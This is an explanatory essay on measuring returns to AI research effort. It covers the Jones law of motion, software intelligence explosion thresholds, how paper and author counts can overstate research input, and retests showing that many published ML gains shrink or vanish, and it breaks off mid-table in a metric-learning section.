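# Publication counts as a measure of AI research effort when many published gains are illusory

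## How growth in research effort is compared with growth in progress

In the economics of innovation, the returns to research effort are the amount of technical progress that a given increase in research brings. Economists have estimated these returns for whole economies and for narrower fields such as crops, medicines and computer chips, and AI forecasters have more recently estimated them for AI software. Any such estimate needs one series of numbers for progress in the field and another for *research input*, the amount of research effort going into it. Good measures of research input are scarce, so AI forecasters have often counted the field's papers or the people who wrote them.

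Suppose a field published 1,000 papers in one year and 2,000 a few years later, but half of the extra 1,000 report an improvement that disappears once the older method is tuned as carefully as the new one. Research input doubled if each paper represents months of somebody's work, but grew by half if papers with illusory gains count as no research at all. The estimate must use one of these growth rates, and the choice changes the result considerably.

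### The law of motion

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) treats economic growth as the number of researchers multiplied by their research productivity. Its best-known example is the computer chip. The density of transistors doubled roughly every two years for nearly half a century, but by the time the paper was written, each doubling took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A steady rate of progress is therefore very little evidence of how hard the work is unless the number of researchers is also known.

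Most forecasters of AI progress use a slightly richer formula, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995 to describe the productivity of a whole economy. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, apply it to software and call it the Jones law of motion:

(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · A^(−β) · I^λ

*A* is the level of technology. For AI it usually means *software efficiency*, which rises as better methods reduce the computation needed for a fixed level of performance. Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) cites an OpenAI analysis in which the computation needed to train an image-recognition system to a given standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. If *A* was 1 in 2012, it was 44 in 2019. *dA/dt* is the speed at which *A* changes, and dividing it by *A* gives a proportional growth rate, such as 30%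 a year.

On the right-hand side, *I* is research input and the constant θ (theta) sets the scale. If hours per person stay the same, counting researcher-hours instead of researchers would change only θ.

The exponent *λ* (lambda) measures how strongly the rate of progress responds to research effort at a given moment. If *λ* is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate. If *λ* is 0.5, doubling the number of researchers raises the rate by only about 41%, perhaps because they duplicate one another's work (economists call this "stepping on toes").

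The exponent *β* (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With β at 0.5, the same team that once produced 30% growth a year will produce 15% after A has quadrupled. Some of the easy gains in AI have already been made and cannot be discovered again. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives the examples of deleting duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it learns from.

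### From two growth rates to one number

The long-run effect of research input on software efficiency depends on the ratio of the two exponents, r = λ/β, which Bloom and his co-authors call the *returns to research effort*. This ratio is the number of times efficiency eventually doubles for each doubling of research input. If r is 2, doubling the input eventually quadruples efficiency.

There is a quick way to get at r without knowing λ or β. Suppose that A and I both grow exponentially at steady rates, g_A and g_I. The left-hand side of the law is then just g_A, a constant, so the right-hand side must be constant too. But A^(−β) shrinks as A grows, at the rate β·g_A, while I^λ grows at the rate λ·g_I. The product stays level only if the two rates cancel:

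λ · g_I = β · g_A, and therefore r = λ/β = g_A / g_I

If software efficiency in a field grows at 30% a year and research input at 20%, r, the ratio of the first rate to the second, is 1.5. With continuous compounding, input doubles about every 3.5 years and efficiency about every 2.3 years, so efficiency doubles one and a half times for each doubling of input. Because input growth is the denominator, overstating it lowers r. If research input had really grown at 10% a year and the other ten percentage points were an artefact of the counting, r would be 3.

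The growth-ratio method asks for very little data, which is most of its appeal, and it pays for this in two ways.

One limitation of comparing growth rates is that it cannot separate λ from β. A field with λ = 1 and β = 2/3 has the same r as one with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, and no statistical method can tell the two fields apart while research input and progress both grow exponentially. Erdil and colleagues find nearly the same problem in US productivity data from 1948 to 2014. The two series are so closely correlated that 67 yearly observations carry about as much information on λ and β separately as three would. They could not even rule out λ = 0 at the usual level of significance, which would mean that the chosen measure of research input had no effect on progress. I have not read of a stronger minimal test for an input measure than whether λ = 0 can be ruled out, and they report that input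 measures often fail it.

The other drawback is that the growth ratio assumes steady growth, which real fields seldom have. If the same hundred people work in a field year after year, the law of motion still predicts progress, though at a falling rate, but g_I is zero, so the ratio is infinite whatever the true r is. Erdil and colleagues show that the method works well when the input keeps rising and λ is large, but can mislead when λ is small. For the chess engine Stockfish, it gave nearly three times the value they got by fitting the law to the detailed record. They treat the method as a rough calculation and prefer statistical fits where the data allow them, but a fit also needs a series for I.

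### Why r = 1 is the dividing line

As long as people do the research, A and I are separate things: better software does not by itself produce more researchers. That changes if AI systems take over all the work. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* sets out the simplest version. Hold the stock of chips fixed. Each doubling of software efficiency then lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so research input is proportional to efficiency, I = cA, where c stands for the hardware. Putting this into the law of motion gives

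(1/A)(dA/dt) = θ · c^λ · A^(λ−β)

If λ is larger than β (r > 1), the growth rate rises as A rises, and in theory A reaches infinity in a finite time. If λ is smaller than β, each improvement still adds researchers, but too few to make up for the increasing difficulty of the problems, so growth slows. If the two are equal (r = 1), growth is exponential. Accelerating progress that comes from AI systems improving AI software, while the stock of hardware stays fixed, is called a *software intelligence explosion*.

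Eth and Davidson explain the same threshold with a toy model that measures research in "papers". It starts with one AI researcher, who writes one paper a month. The first two papers double efficiency, so the same hardware can run two AI researchers, and each later doubling doubles that number again. Their two cases differ only in how quickly the number of papers needed for a doubling rises. It triples each time in the case where progress slows and grows by half each time in the case where progress accelerates.

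| Doubling of efficiency | AI researchers at work | Papers needed (fizzling) | Months taken | Papers needed (accelerating) | Months taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but the cases differ in whether the number of papers needed per doubling grows faster or slower than the workforce, which doubles each time. If the number of papers also doubles each time (2, 4, 8), every doubling takes two months and r = 1. If it triples, r is about 0.63, and if it grows by half, r is about 1.7. When it grows by half, progress accelerates. Each doubling takes a quarter less time than the one before, and the doubling times add up to eight months, when the toy model reaches infinity, though real software would meet physical limits first.

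Progress can be fast at first even when r is below 1. Forethought works through a case in which r is 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month. Each doubling then takes about 35% longer than the one before, but the first year still brings roughly a 30-fold improvement.

The threshold also depends on the assumption that research requires only thinking, but AI researchers need chips to run experiments. Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, consider a case where computing power has a weight of about two-thirds in research and labour one-third. If the number of chips is fixed, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research input by only about 26%, and r has to exceed 3 before progress accelerates. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) treats the ability to replace computing power with labour as a separate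 condition, in addition to progress outpacing the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. The loop also requires A to measure how efficiently AI systems *run*, but, as Epoch AI points out, the figures for computer vision measure how efficiently they are trained.

These objections change the threshold that r has to exceed, but estimating r still requires a figure for research input.

### What a paper stands for

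The two common stand-ins for research effort are the *publication count*, which is the number of papers a field produces in a year, and the *unique-author count*, which is the number of different people who published in the field that year. Someone with five papers adds five to the first and one to the second. Erdil and colleagues use unique authors for their AI estimates, while Ho and Whitfill count papers, partly because this gives more weight to more productive researchers. Both counts depend on published papers, so a large number of poor papers can inflate both.

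An *illusory gain* is a published improvement that disappears in a fair comparison with the old method. It can come from a *weak baseline*, an older method that the researchers tuned poorly or chose badly, which makes the new method look better. Suppose a team tries fifty settings for its own method and leaves the older one on its defaults. Some or all of the reported margin may come from the extra tuning, even though the team was honest and may have worked very hard.

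Eth and Davidson's toy model treats a paper as both what an AI researcher produces in a month and a fixed increment of progress, so effort and progress always move together. In a real field they can diverge, and economists have used the same kind of document to measure both. Bloom and colleagues measure research on cancer and heart disease by the number of medical publications, and note that other studies had treated such publications as output. Patents have also been used both ways. Erdil and colleagues warn that a change in patent law can change the number of filings without much change in the research behind them. If a law raises filings in this way, an economist who uses them to measure effort will see input jump while progress continues as before, and will conclude that effort hardly matters.

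There is a decent case for counting papers whose gains are illusory. The I in the law of motion is research effort, which includes failed attempts. A laboratory that tests ten ideas and keeps one has still done the work of testing ten. But some papers may have taken little work, or work aimed more at getting published than at making software efficient, in which case the count overstates research effort.

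In the earlier example, a field's papers went from 1,000 to 2,000. If its software efficiency doubled over the same years, counting every paper gives one doubling of efficiency for one doubling of input, so r is 1, exactly on the dividing line. If the 500 illusory papers are excluded, input grew by only half and r is about 1.7, the same as in the accelerating version of the toy model. The choice between these figures depends on whether a paper is a sign of effort or progress.

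## Estimates that use papers or authors as the research input

Economists used paper counts to measure research effort in medicine before forecasters did so in AI. Bloom and colleagues wanted to measure how much research it takes to reduce deaths from cancer and heart disease, but found it difficult to break research spending down by disease. Instead, they counted every paper filed under the disease's subject heading in PubMed, the US National Library of Medicine's database of medical papers. They also made a narrower count of clinical trials alone.

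The measure of progress was years of life saved. For cancer, this is the share of deaths that cancer causes, times the years of life a typical victim loses, times the percentage fall in cancer mortality. Dividing the years of life saved by the number of papers gives research productivity, or progress per unit of effort.

| Disease and period | Rise in all publications | Fall in productivity per publication | Rise in clinical trials | Fall in productivity per trial |
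|---|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers, 1975–2006 | 3.5-fold | 1.2-fold | 14.1-fold | 4.8-fold |
| Breast cancer, 1975–2006 | 5.9-fold | 8.2-fold | 16.3-fold | 22.6-fold |
| Heart disease, 1968–2011 | 5.1-fold | 5.3-fold | 24.2-fold | 25.3-fold |

Both estimates use the same years of life saved and differ only in whether they divide by publications or trials. For cancer as a whole, productivity per publication fell at a rate that would halve it in 116 years, while productivity per trial halved about every 14 years. It isn't obvious which count better measures research effort. Trials are probably more alike in size than medical papers in general, but the fourteenfold rise in published trials may partly reflect a change in how doctors test treatments.

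The estimated trend also depends on which dates are compared. Productivity in cancer research rose between 1975 and the mid-1980s and then began to fall, so a comparison of only the first and last years would miss the change in direction. Each published cancer trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006.

There is some independent evidence that these counts track useful work. Bloom and colleagues cite a 2017 analysis by the economist Frank Lichtenberg, who compared cancers of different parts of the body between 1999 and 2013 and found that the number of papers on a cancer was correlated with later mortality from it. However, researchers may also move to a disease once treatments for it begin to look promising, in which case the correlation would partly reflect the effect of medical progress on publication.

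None of this gives a value of r for medicine. Life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade, whereas the law of motion describes steady percentage growth. If output were measured in years, the estimate of β would depend on the units.

### How much the choice of input matters

Alexey Guzey and co-authors objected in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and his colleagues do not hold under other reasonable measures of research input, especially for computer chips. Erdil and colleagues, who report the criticism, think it also applies to the figures for the whole US economy. They think the criticism is stronger because they could not show that the chosen input had any effect on US productivity.

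The original paper includes enough alternative measures to test part of the objection. For chips, Bloom and colleagues estimated in several ways how much of each company's research spending went to semiconductors. Research productivity between 1971 and 2014 fell 8-fold on the narrowest industry-wide measure and 26-fold on the broadest. It fell 347-fold when they counted only Intel, which was tiny in 1971. For corn, productivity fell 52-fold if research means breeding and genetic modification, but 12-fold if it also includes protecting crops from pests and weeds. For cotton, productivity fell nearly fourfold on the narrower definition but rose on the broader one.

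So Guzey and his co-authors are right about the size of the effect but, except in the case of cotton, less clearly right about its direction. This does little damage to Bloom and his colleagues' claim that ideas are getting harder to find, since an 8-fold fall in productivity supports it about as well as a 26-fold fall. It matters more for AI forecasters, who want to know whether r is above or below 1, because an error can easily move an estimate across that threshold without changing the direction of the trend.

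### Counting authors in machine learning

Tamay Besiroglu, later a co-author of *Estimating Idea Production*, applied the approach to AI in a 2020 master's thesis. According to *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, from What's New Under the Sun, Besiroglu counted the unique authors who published on each area of machine learning in two large collections of papers, Web of Science and arXiv. Besiroglu measured progress using results on 93 standard benchmarks, such as accuracy in classifying a fixed set of images. Of these, 56 were for computer vision, and the rest covered language processing and machine learning on graphs (data in the form of networks).

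The number of vision researchers rose about tenfold, but progress on the benchmarks did not speed up. Besiroglu estimated that research productivity fell by 4% to 26%. This must be a rate per period, presumably per year, because a tenfold rise in researchers with no faster progress means productivity fell by about 90% in total.

One objection is that much of the new research may have had other aims. Breeding corn to resist drought, for example, is useful but does not raise yields in a wet year. What's New Under the Sun calculates that because research on corn rose between 6-fold and 20-fold, the share aimed at yields would have had to fall by 83% to 95% for productivity to have stayed constant. The same calculation for computer vision gives a fall of 90%. That is a large fall, but vision research has many more purposes than corn breeding, and a paper on reading medical scans or saving battery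 life in a phone may not improve any of the 56 measures.

Falling productivity does not show that r is below 1. Since growth is the number of researchers times their productivity, productivity must fall whenever the number of researchers rises and growth stays the same, whatever r is. In the clearest case, chips, productivity fell steeply, but Bloom and colleagues estimate β at 0.2, assuming that λ is 1, which makes r about 5.

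To estimate r for software, Erdil and colleagues needed progress in the form of an efficiency gain rather than a benchmark score. They took published estimates for four fields:

- In computer vision, the computation needed for a given result halved every 9 months between 2012 and 2022.
- In reinforcement learning, where a program learns by trial and error, the estimate covers 2015 to 2019 and concerns the amount of practice the program needs, which halved every 11 months.
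- SAT solvers are programs that look for a way to make a long logical formula true. Their efficiency doubled every 2 years between 1997 and 2018.
- Linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints, became nine times as efficient between 1998 and 2018, which is a doubling every 6.3 years.

The figure for SAT solvers is less certain than it looks. One study concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and Erdil and colleagues derived the figure by combining that conclusion with the usual two-year doubling time for hardware.

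The research input was the number of unique authors with papers in OpenAlex, an open database that labels scholarly works by subject. Vision papers had to have both the "computer vision" and "deep learning" (the use of many-layered neural networks) labels, while papers in each of the other fields needed only one label.

The paper's doubling times for efficiency and its growth-ratio estimate of r imply how fast the author counts grew. For vision, a doubling time of 9 months is a logarithmic growth rate of ln 2 / 0.75, or about 0.92 a year. The growth ratio is 1.45, so the number of authors must have grown at a logarithmic rate of 0.92 / 1.45, or about 0.64 a year. This multiplies the count by e^0.64, or about 1.9, every year.

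| Field | Efficiency growth (log, per year) | Implied author growth (log, per year) | Growth-ratio r | Median r | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 0.92 | 0.64 | 1.45 | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.76 | 0.46 | 1.66 | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 |
| SAT solvers | 0.35 | 0.083 | 4.17 | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 |
| Linear programming | 0.11 | 0.073 | 1.51 | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 |

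SAT solvers have by far the highest r because the denominator, growth in the number of authors, is small for them. Computer vision's efficiency grew 2.7 times as fast as that of SAT solvers, but its author count grew nearly 8 times as fast. Author counts are therefore the first thing to check when research seems much more productive in one field than in another.

At 0.64 a year, the number of vision authors rises about 600-fold in ten years, and research productivity falls by almost half every year even though r is above 1. Some of that growth was surely real, since deep learning took over the field in roughly 2012. But many vision researchers were already using other methods in 2012, and they enter this count only once one of their papers is labeled deep learning. Experienced researchers who switch methods therefore add to the count just as new researchers do.

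### One growth rate and a prior

The medians and intervals in the table come from a Bayesian calculation. Such a calculation starts with a prior (a spread of plausible values for each unknown) and then gives more weight to the values that predict the data well. Erdil and colleagues chose deliberately vague priors. λ and β each had a prior median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.08 to 12.7, so their ratio r also had a prior median of 1, with a 90% range from 0.027 to 37.5.

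Each field then had only one observation, the total gain in efficiency over the period. In linear programming, efficiency rose ninefold while the number of authors rose roughly fourfold. The model has four unknowns (λ, β, the scale constant θ and the amount of random noise), so a single observation cannot determine them, but it can rule out combinations that would have predicted, say, a twofold or 1,000-fold gain. This narrowed the range for r from three orders of magnitude to about one for linear programming, and to a factor of three for vision.

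The data do narrow the estimates, but mostly for the ratio of the exponents λ and β. The estimates of the separate exponents stay close to their priors, and the 90% interval for λ in computer vision still runs from 0.29 to 6.0. All four median values of λ are above 1, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. The median for SAT solvers is 2.14, which implies that doubling the number of authors would make progress more than four times as fast. Sequeira and Neves (2020) surveyed earlier estimates and found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding researchers, so λ is probably below 1. Errors in λ and β may cancel in the ratio, but they may not cancel completely if λ is small. The fitted λ was only 0.39 for Stockfish, which has much better data.

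The estimates also depend on the choice of priors, which Erdil and colleagues describe as quite significant. They had to specify how fast they would have expected each field to progress at the outset. If the observed progress is much slower than that, the calculation tends to attribute part of the shortfall to diminishing returns, which lowers r. The choice of priors may partly explain why the median for linear programming is 1.08 when the growth ratio is 1.51.

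None of the intervals allow for error in the author counts, because the calculation takes the growth in authors as given and finds the values of r that fit it. There is also too little data to test one input measure against another, and the paper says the results are useful only if the choice of input was good. The narrow interval for vision is therefore less reassuring than it appears. It is probably narrow because efficiency and authors both grew so much that the starting point hardly matters and the ratio of the two growth rates almost entirely determines r. Vision's estimate is thus the most precise of any field's, but it also depends the most on the author count.

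### Papers instead of authors

Ho and Whitfill use the same Bayesian method but count papers. They keep the two labels for computer vision, and for language models they require both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". Their central estimates of r are above 1 for vision, reinforcement learning and language models. The estimate for language models is the highest, and its 90% interval lies entirely above 1. The three fields' intervals are so wide that they overlap considerably, and Ho and Whitfill do not claim to have shown that the fields differ.

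One reason to prefer paper counts is that they give productive researchers more weight, whereas an author count treats a student with one workshop paper the same as someone who wrote ten papers that year. But a paper count is an improvement only if each of the ten papers took about as much work as the student's one. If the prolific author split a single project into ten short papers, or was listed as an author on ten projects that other people carried out, the author count is more accurate.

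A little bookkeeping shows how the two counts can drift apart. Add up the names on all of a field's papers in a year. The total is the number of papers *P* times the average number of authors per paper, *a*. It is also the number of unique authors *U* times the average number of papers per author, *p*. So P · a = U · p, and in growth rates

g_P = g_U + g_p − g_a

The number of papers grows faster than the number of authors if people publish more often, and more slowly if teams get larger. If both happen at the same rate, the effects cancel and a forecaster gets the same growth rate from either count.

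Suppose that papers per author rose by 5% a year while teams stayed the same size. In computer vision, input growth would go from 0.64 to 0.69 and the growth ratio from 1.45 to about 1.34, a small change. In linear programming, input growth would go from 0.073 to 0.123 and the growth ratio would fall from 1.51 to about 0.9, below the dividing line of 1. Slow-growing fields have steadier counts, but their estimates of r are the most sensitive to small changes in publishing habits.

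Both counts also miss anyone who spends the year training models at a company and publishes nothing. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that papers are a poor stand-in for such work, and they make another estimate from one company's staff and computing power.

### Where a field ends

Anyone counting papers must also decide which ones belong to the field. Ho and Whitfill give the example of the residual connection, a shortcut that lets information skip a layer of a neural network. The Transformer, the design modern language models are based on, uses residual connections, and the idea owes a lot to computer vision. Economists call such benefits from one field's research to another *spillovers*. A count of language papers therefore leaves out some of the research that improved language models. Adding all computer vision papers would not fix this, because most of them have nothing to do with language.

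Bloom and colleagues decided that spillovers did not threaten their conclusion. If chipmakers benefit from uncounted discoveries in materials science, chip researchers look more productive than they are, yet their measured productivity still fell. The argument fails only if spillovers were larger at the beginning of the period than at the end, and Bloom and colleagues knew of no evidence for that. They were stricter about cases where outside research dominated. They dropped the price of artificial light, otherwise a good example, because they could not assemble a series that covered electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs.

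This defence supports a claim about direction but does little to support an estimate of r. Suppose that the efficiency of language models grows at 0.5 a year in logarithms and the number of language papers at 0.4, which gives an r of 1.25. If half of the effective research input comes from a neighbouring field that grows at only 0.1, total input grows at about 0.25 and r is 2. If the neighbouring field grows at 0.8, total input grows at 0.6 and r is about 0.83. Counting the missing research therefore raises r if that research grew more slowly than the language papers, and lowers r if it grew faster.

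Ho and Whitfill lean towards thinking that the true returns are higher than measured. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at AI companies, so including it would lower the growth of the input. Erdil and colleagues similarly say that in new fields a narrow count usually grows faster than a broad one because it starts from a smaller base. But they also mention the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which has grown very fast and which no count of papers or authors includes. Leaving it out raises the estimate of r.

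Narrow and broad counts of papers can give very different estimates of r. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, found that the number of AI papers has doubled about every ten years over the long run, a growth rate of 0.07. Using that rate as the input for computer vision would give an r of about 13 instead of 1.45. An r of 13 isn't credible, because the long-run average includes decades before 2012 and most AI papers are not about vision. But there is no agreed cutoff between the two counts, and database labels don't provide a principled one.

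Douglas and Verstyuk were not trying to estimate r, and they treat papers as something that research *produces*. Their inputs are the number of people in computing occupations, L, and the stock of computing power, K, which they combine as

Y = A · K^0.2 · L^0.8

where A is now a general productivity term. The exponents come from the finding that US research organisations pay out about 80% of the value they add as wages and benefits. Computing power doubled roughly every two years, and with an exponent of 0.2 this by itself would double the output every ten years, close to what happened to papers.

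This can be read as a defence of paper counts as a measure of effort as well as a rejection of them. If the number of papers depends in a steady way on the people and machines at work, a forecaster who lacks data on people and machines can use papers instead. The formula fits fairly well over the whole period, as one would expect when every series rises, but in the last decade of the data there were mostly fewer papers than it predicts. Taken at face value, this means research effort has lately grown faster than the number of papers, so estimates of r based on paper counts are too high. The evidence is thin, because the inputs cover the whole US computing sector and Douglas and Verstyuk assume AI's share of computing power stayed constant. They think the share has risen in recent years, which would make the shortfall even larger.

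## Retests of published gains

A count of papers or authors includes work whose reported improvement is illusory. The *replication share*, s, is the share of papers whose claimed gain survives a fair retest, which compares the old and new methods again with equal tuning, data and computing power. Researchers have run such retests in several areas of machine learning, and in most of them much of the claimed gain disappeared, but it is harder to derive a usable value of s from their results.

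### Faster optimizers for language models

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a neural network's parameters after each batch of training data. A faster one reduces the computation needed for training, which is a clear gain in software efficiency. Most developers of large language models have used AdamW, although researchers have proposed many replacements. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) lists ten with published claims of a speedup over AdamW. The claimed speedup is a factor of 2 for eight of them, 1.4 for one and 3 for one.

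They then compared AdamW with ten alternatives, including several from that list, on language models of 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters. For each optimizer they varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly helped, and repeated the process until no change did. They also fitted a curve to AdamW's results at different amounts of training data and used it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match each rival. The speedup is that amount divided by the amount the rival used.

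No alternative optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as a well-tuned AdamW, and the advantage shrank to about 1.1 times as the models grew to 1.2 billion parameters. At that size, Muon, one of the alternatives, also averaged no better than AdamW on ten standard tests (67.0 against 67.2).

The main reason for the difference is unequal tuning. Many of the original papers took AdamW's settings from the published recipe for GPT-3. Wen and colleagues changed only the recipe's learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, and AdamW became up to twice as fast on a 100-million-parameter model. A paper that used the recipe unchanged could therefore report a twofold speedup for an optimizer no better than AdamW. Soap's developers, who claimed the factor of 1.4, had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim comes closest to the retest.

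A comparison can mislead even when the baseline is tuned. The original Sophia experiments used a tuned learning rate for AdamW, but their code did not fully shuffle the training data, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower. With properly shuffled data, Sophia had no significant advantage over AdamW on models below half a billion parameters.

A retest can also be unfair to the new method. Wen and colleagues predicted the best settings for their largest models from smaller models, and they checked the prediction with a full search only for AdamW. *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) covers the same family of optimizers as Muon and Soap and reports consistent speedups of nearly 1.4 times for models from 190 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The speedups quickly vanished when the settings were not rescaled correctly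 for larger models. Imperfect tuning of the newer optimizers may therefore partly explain the decline to 1.1 in Wen and colleagues' retest.

The result of a comparison can also depend on whether the methods get equal data or equal time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon beat its rival on all four tasks with equal data, but that with equal time the ranking depended on model size, batch size and code quality.

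Of the ten alternatives, seven were at least somewhat faster than AdamW, two that mainly save memory roughly matched it, and Sophia showed no significant gain. These results give an s of 0.7 if any real speedup counts as a success, but zero if an optimizer has to be twice as fast. Neither figure describes the field, because the ten are not a sample of papers.

A gain can also be smaller than claimed without being zero. A speedup of 2 is one doubling, 1.4 is about half a doubling, and 1.1 is about a seventh. If every paper in a field claimed a speedup of 2 and delivered 1.1, the field would have an s of 1 by the lenient standard but would have made only about a seventh of the progress it reported.

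### Reasoning gains and random variation

Scores on mathematics tests vary more from run to run than optimizer speedups do, because a language model chooses its words partly at random. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, ran nine models 20 times each on three such tests. The standard deviation of a model's score ranged from 5 to 15 percentage points. One popular test, taken from the 2024 AIME (an American school competition), has only 30 problems, so each correct answer adds 3.3 points. Running the same model on different computers changed its score by up to 8 points.

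Many teams had used reinforcement learning to try to improve the same small model, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the resulting models with the same software, a length limit that allowed long answers, and the best settings for each model. The scores below are percentages of problems solved, averaged over ten runs for AIME and three for OlympiadBench.

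| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1 1.5B (starting point) | 28.7 | 22.3 | 52.4 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 | 21.3 | 53.2 |
| Open-RS2 | 31.3 | 22.7 | 53.7 |
| Open-RS3 | 29.7 | 24.7 | 51.8 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 | 24.0 | 53.9 |
| II-Thought | 32.0 | 24.0 | 54.9 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 | 27.0 | 56.5 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 | 30.3 | 55.5 |

The three Open-RS models were reported to have gained 10–15%, but in the retest none was significantly better than the model it started from. II-Thought and FastCuRL improved modestly on the 2024 problems but much less on those from 2025, and only DeepScaleR's gains were robust.

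The starting model's score on AIME 2024 has a standard deviation of 4.8 points. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best of ten runs of the unchanged model will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, or roughly 36%, which is close to FastCuRL's average. Even if a team runs each model only once and reports the result, a useless change will appear to improve the score by 7 points or more about 15% of the time. If teams write a paper when the score goes up and try something else when it doesn't, the published record will contain many of these lucky runs.

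Some of the reported gains held up well. Supervised finetuning, meaning training a model on worked solutions from a stronger one, raised a 7-billion-parameter model from 12.3% to 30.5% on AIME 2024 and from 7.3% to 26.0% on AIME 2025. Reinforcement learning also helped when it started from a raw model that had only learned to predict text. One method, Oat-Zero, took such a model from 51.7% to 73.5% on a set of 500 mathematics problems. But Qwen, which released the raw model, had also released a version trained to follow instructions, and that version scored 74.7%, about a point higher than Oat-Zero.

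Six projects in the retest used reinforcement learning to make a version of R1 more accurate. One produced a robust gain, two produced gains that mostly failed to carry over to new problems, and three produced no significant gain. That puts s at one in six by a strict standard and one in two by a lenient one. STILL-3, which had no significant gain, still averaged 6 points more than its starting point on one AIME test and 1.7 points more on the other. With 30 problems, it is very hard to tell a true gain of two points from no gain.

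### Replications by AI agents

Both retests took a lot of expert work and covered a few dozen methods at most. In 2026 several groups used AI agents to run retests instead, and their results look much worse for the papers.

The company SAI used agents to rerun experiments from all 168 papers selected for oral presentation at that year's ICML, a leading machine learning conference. According to 机器之心's *OpenAI研究员：我们都不读论文了* (2026), a Chinese news report, the agents completed 105 reproductions. They confirmed more than 40% of the paper's claims in 34 cases and more than 80% in eight. *AI倒查论文100年！99.2%的顶刊都有问题* (程, 2026) gives the same counts, but out of the 92 papers with at least five checkable claims. Either way, fewer than one paper in ten had more than 80% of its claims confirmed.

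A public challenge organised by Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, covered many more papers. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* reports that 1,221 participants used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers in 19 days. An automated judge accepted at least one claim in 51% of the papers and every claim in 12% (266 papers). It found at least one false or contested claim in 23%.

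These percentages are not estimates of s and can be above or below it. A reproduction tests whether the paper's own experiment gives the same number again, whereas a fair retest tests whether the older method would have done as well with equal care. An optimizer paper that left AdamW on the GPT-3 settings would reproduce perfectly, including its twofold speedup, while a paper with a missing file would fail to reproduce even if its gain were real.

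Many of the failures do look more like the missing file. 程 lists incomplete code, broken software dependencies and four papers that relied on models since withdrawn from service. There were more serious problems too. One paper's selling point was that it trained only 0.77% of a model's parameters, but the figure for the released model was 6.31%.

Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, give a rough idea of how many failures are the paper's fault. They checked 133 tables and figures from 36 papers, after asking the papers' authors what their code could and could not reproduce. Of the 85 checks that failed, 68 gave no reason to ask the authors for anything, usually because of limits such as restricted data or very long experiments. About four failures in five were therefore evidence neither for nor against the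 paper. Three of the 48 successful checks turned up something to fix.

Agents also make mistakes. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four agents 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, another leading conference. They set one result to reproduce and a computing time limit for each paper in advance. The best agent reproduced the result for 41% of papers where the code, data and a trained model had been released. The best rate was 27% where the agent had to train the model, and 15% where it also had to write the code. Failed attempts used only 29% of the allowed computing time on average, so most agents gave up early. In 63 of the 400 runs, the agent implemented the method without checking any part of it against the paper's numbers. A stronger agent would probably have reproduced more of the papers.

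Another problem with the Hugging Face challenge is that participants chose what to test. Hugging Face's *ICML 2026 Agent Repro* page offered a prize for the best falsification, which gave some participants a reason to look for weak papers, while the points for verified claims gave others a reason to pick easy ones. Independent teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, almost as many as the judge counted as fully reproduced. Dong and colleagues report that the organisers also withdrew one claimed falsification after noticing that it compared running times in different units.

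### The metric learning case

Complaints about illusory gains are older than language models. The clearest early case is metric learning, which trains a neural network to turn each image into a point in space so that images of the same thing lie close together. It is useful for verifying faces and searching large image collections.

Most papers in the field propose a new *loss function*, the quantity that training tries to reduce. One of the oldest, the contrastive loss, is

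L = [d_p − m_pos]₊ + [m_neg − d_n]₊

where d_p is the distance between two images of the same thing, d_n is the distance between images of different things, and [x]₊ means x if x is positive and zero otherwise. The loss falls as matching images move to within m_pos of each other and other pairs move at least m_neg apart. Later papers used groups of three images, angles instead of distances, or cleverer ways to choose which pairs to train on.

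From about 2016, metric learning papers reported large advances year after year, often more than doubling the accuracy of decade-old methods. *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (Musgrave, Belongie and Lim, 2020) examined how these papers made their comparisons. A widely cited 2017 paper claimed a huge improvement, but it used the ResNet50 network while the competing methods used the older GoogleNet. The table gives each network's accuracy before any metric learning, as the percentage of images whose nearest neighbour shows the same kind of bird, car or product.

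| Network | Birds | Cars | Products |
|---|---|---|---|
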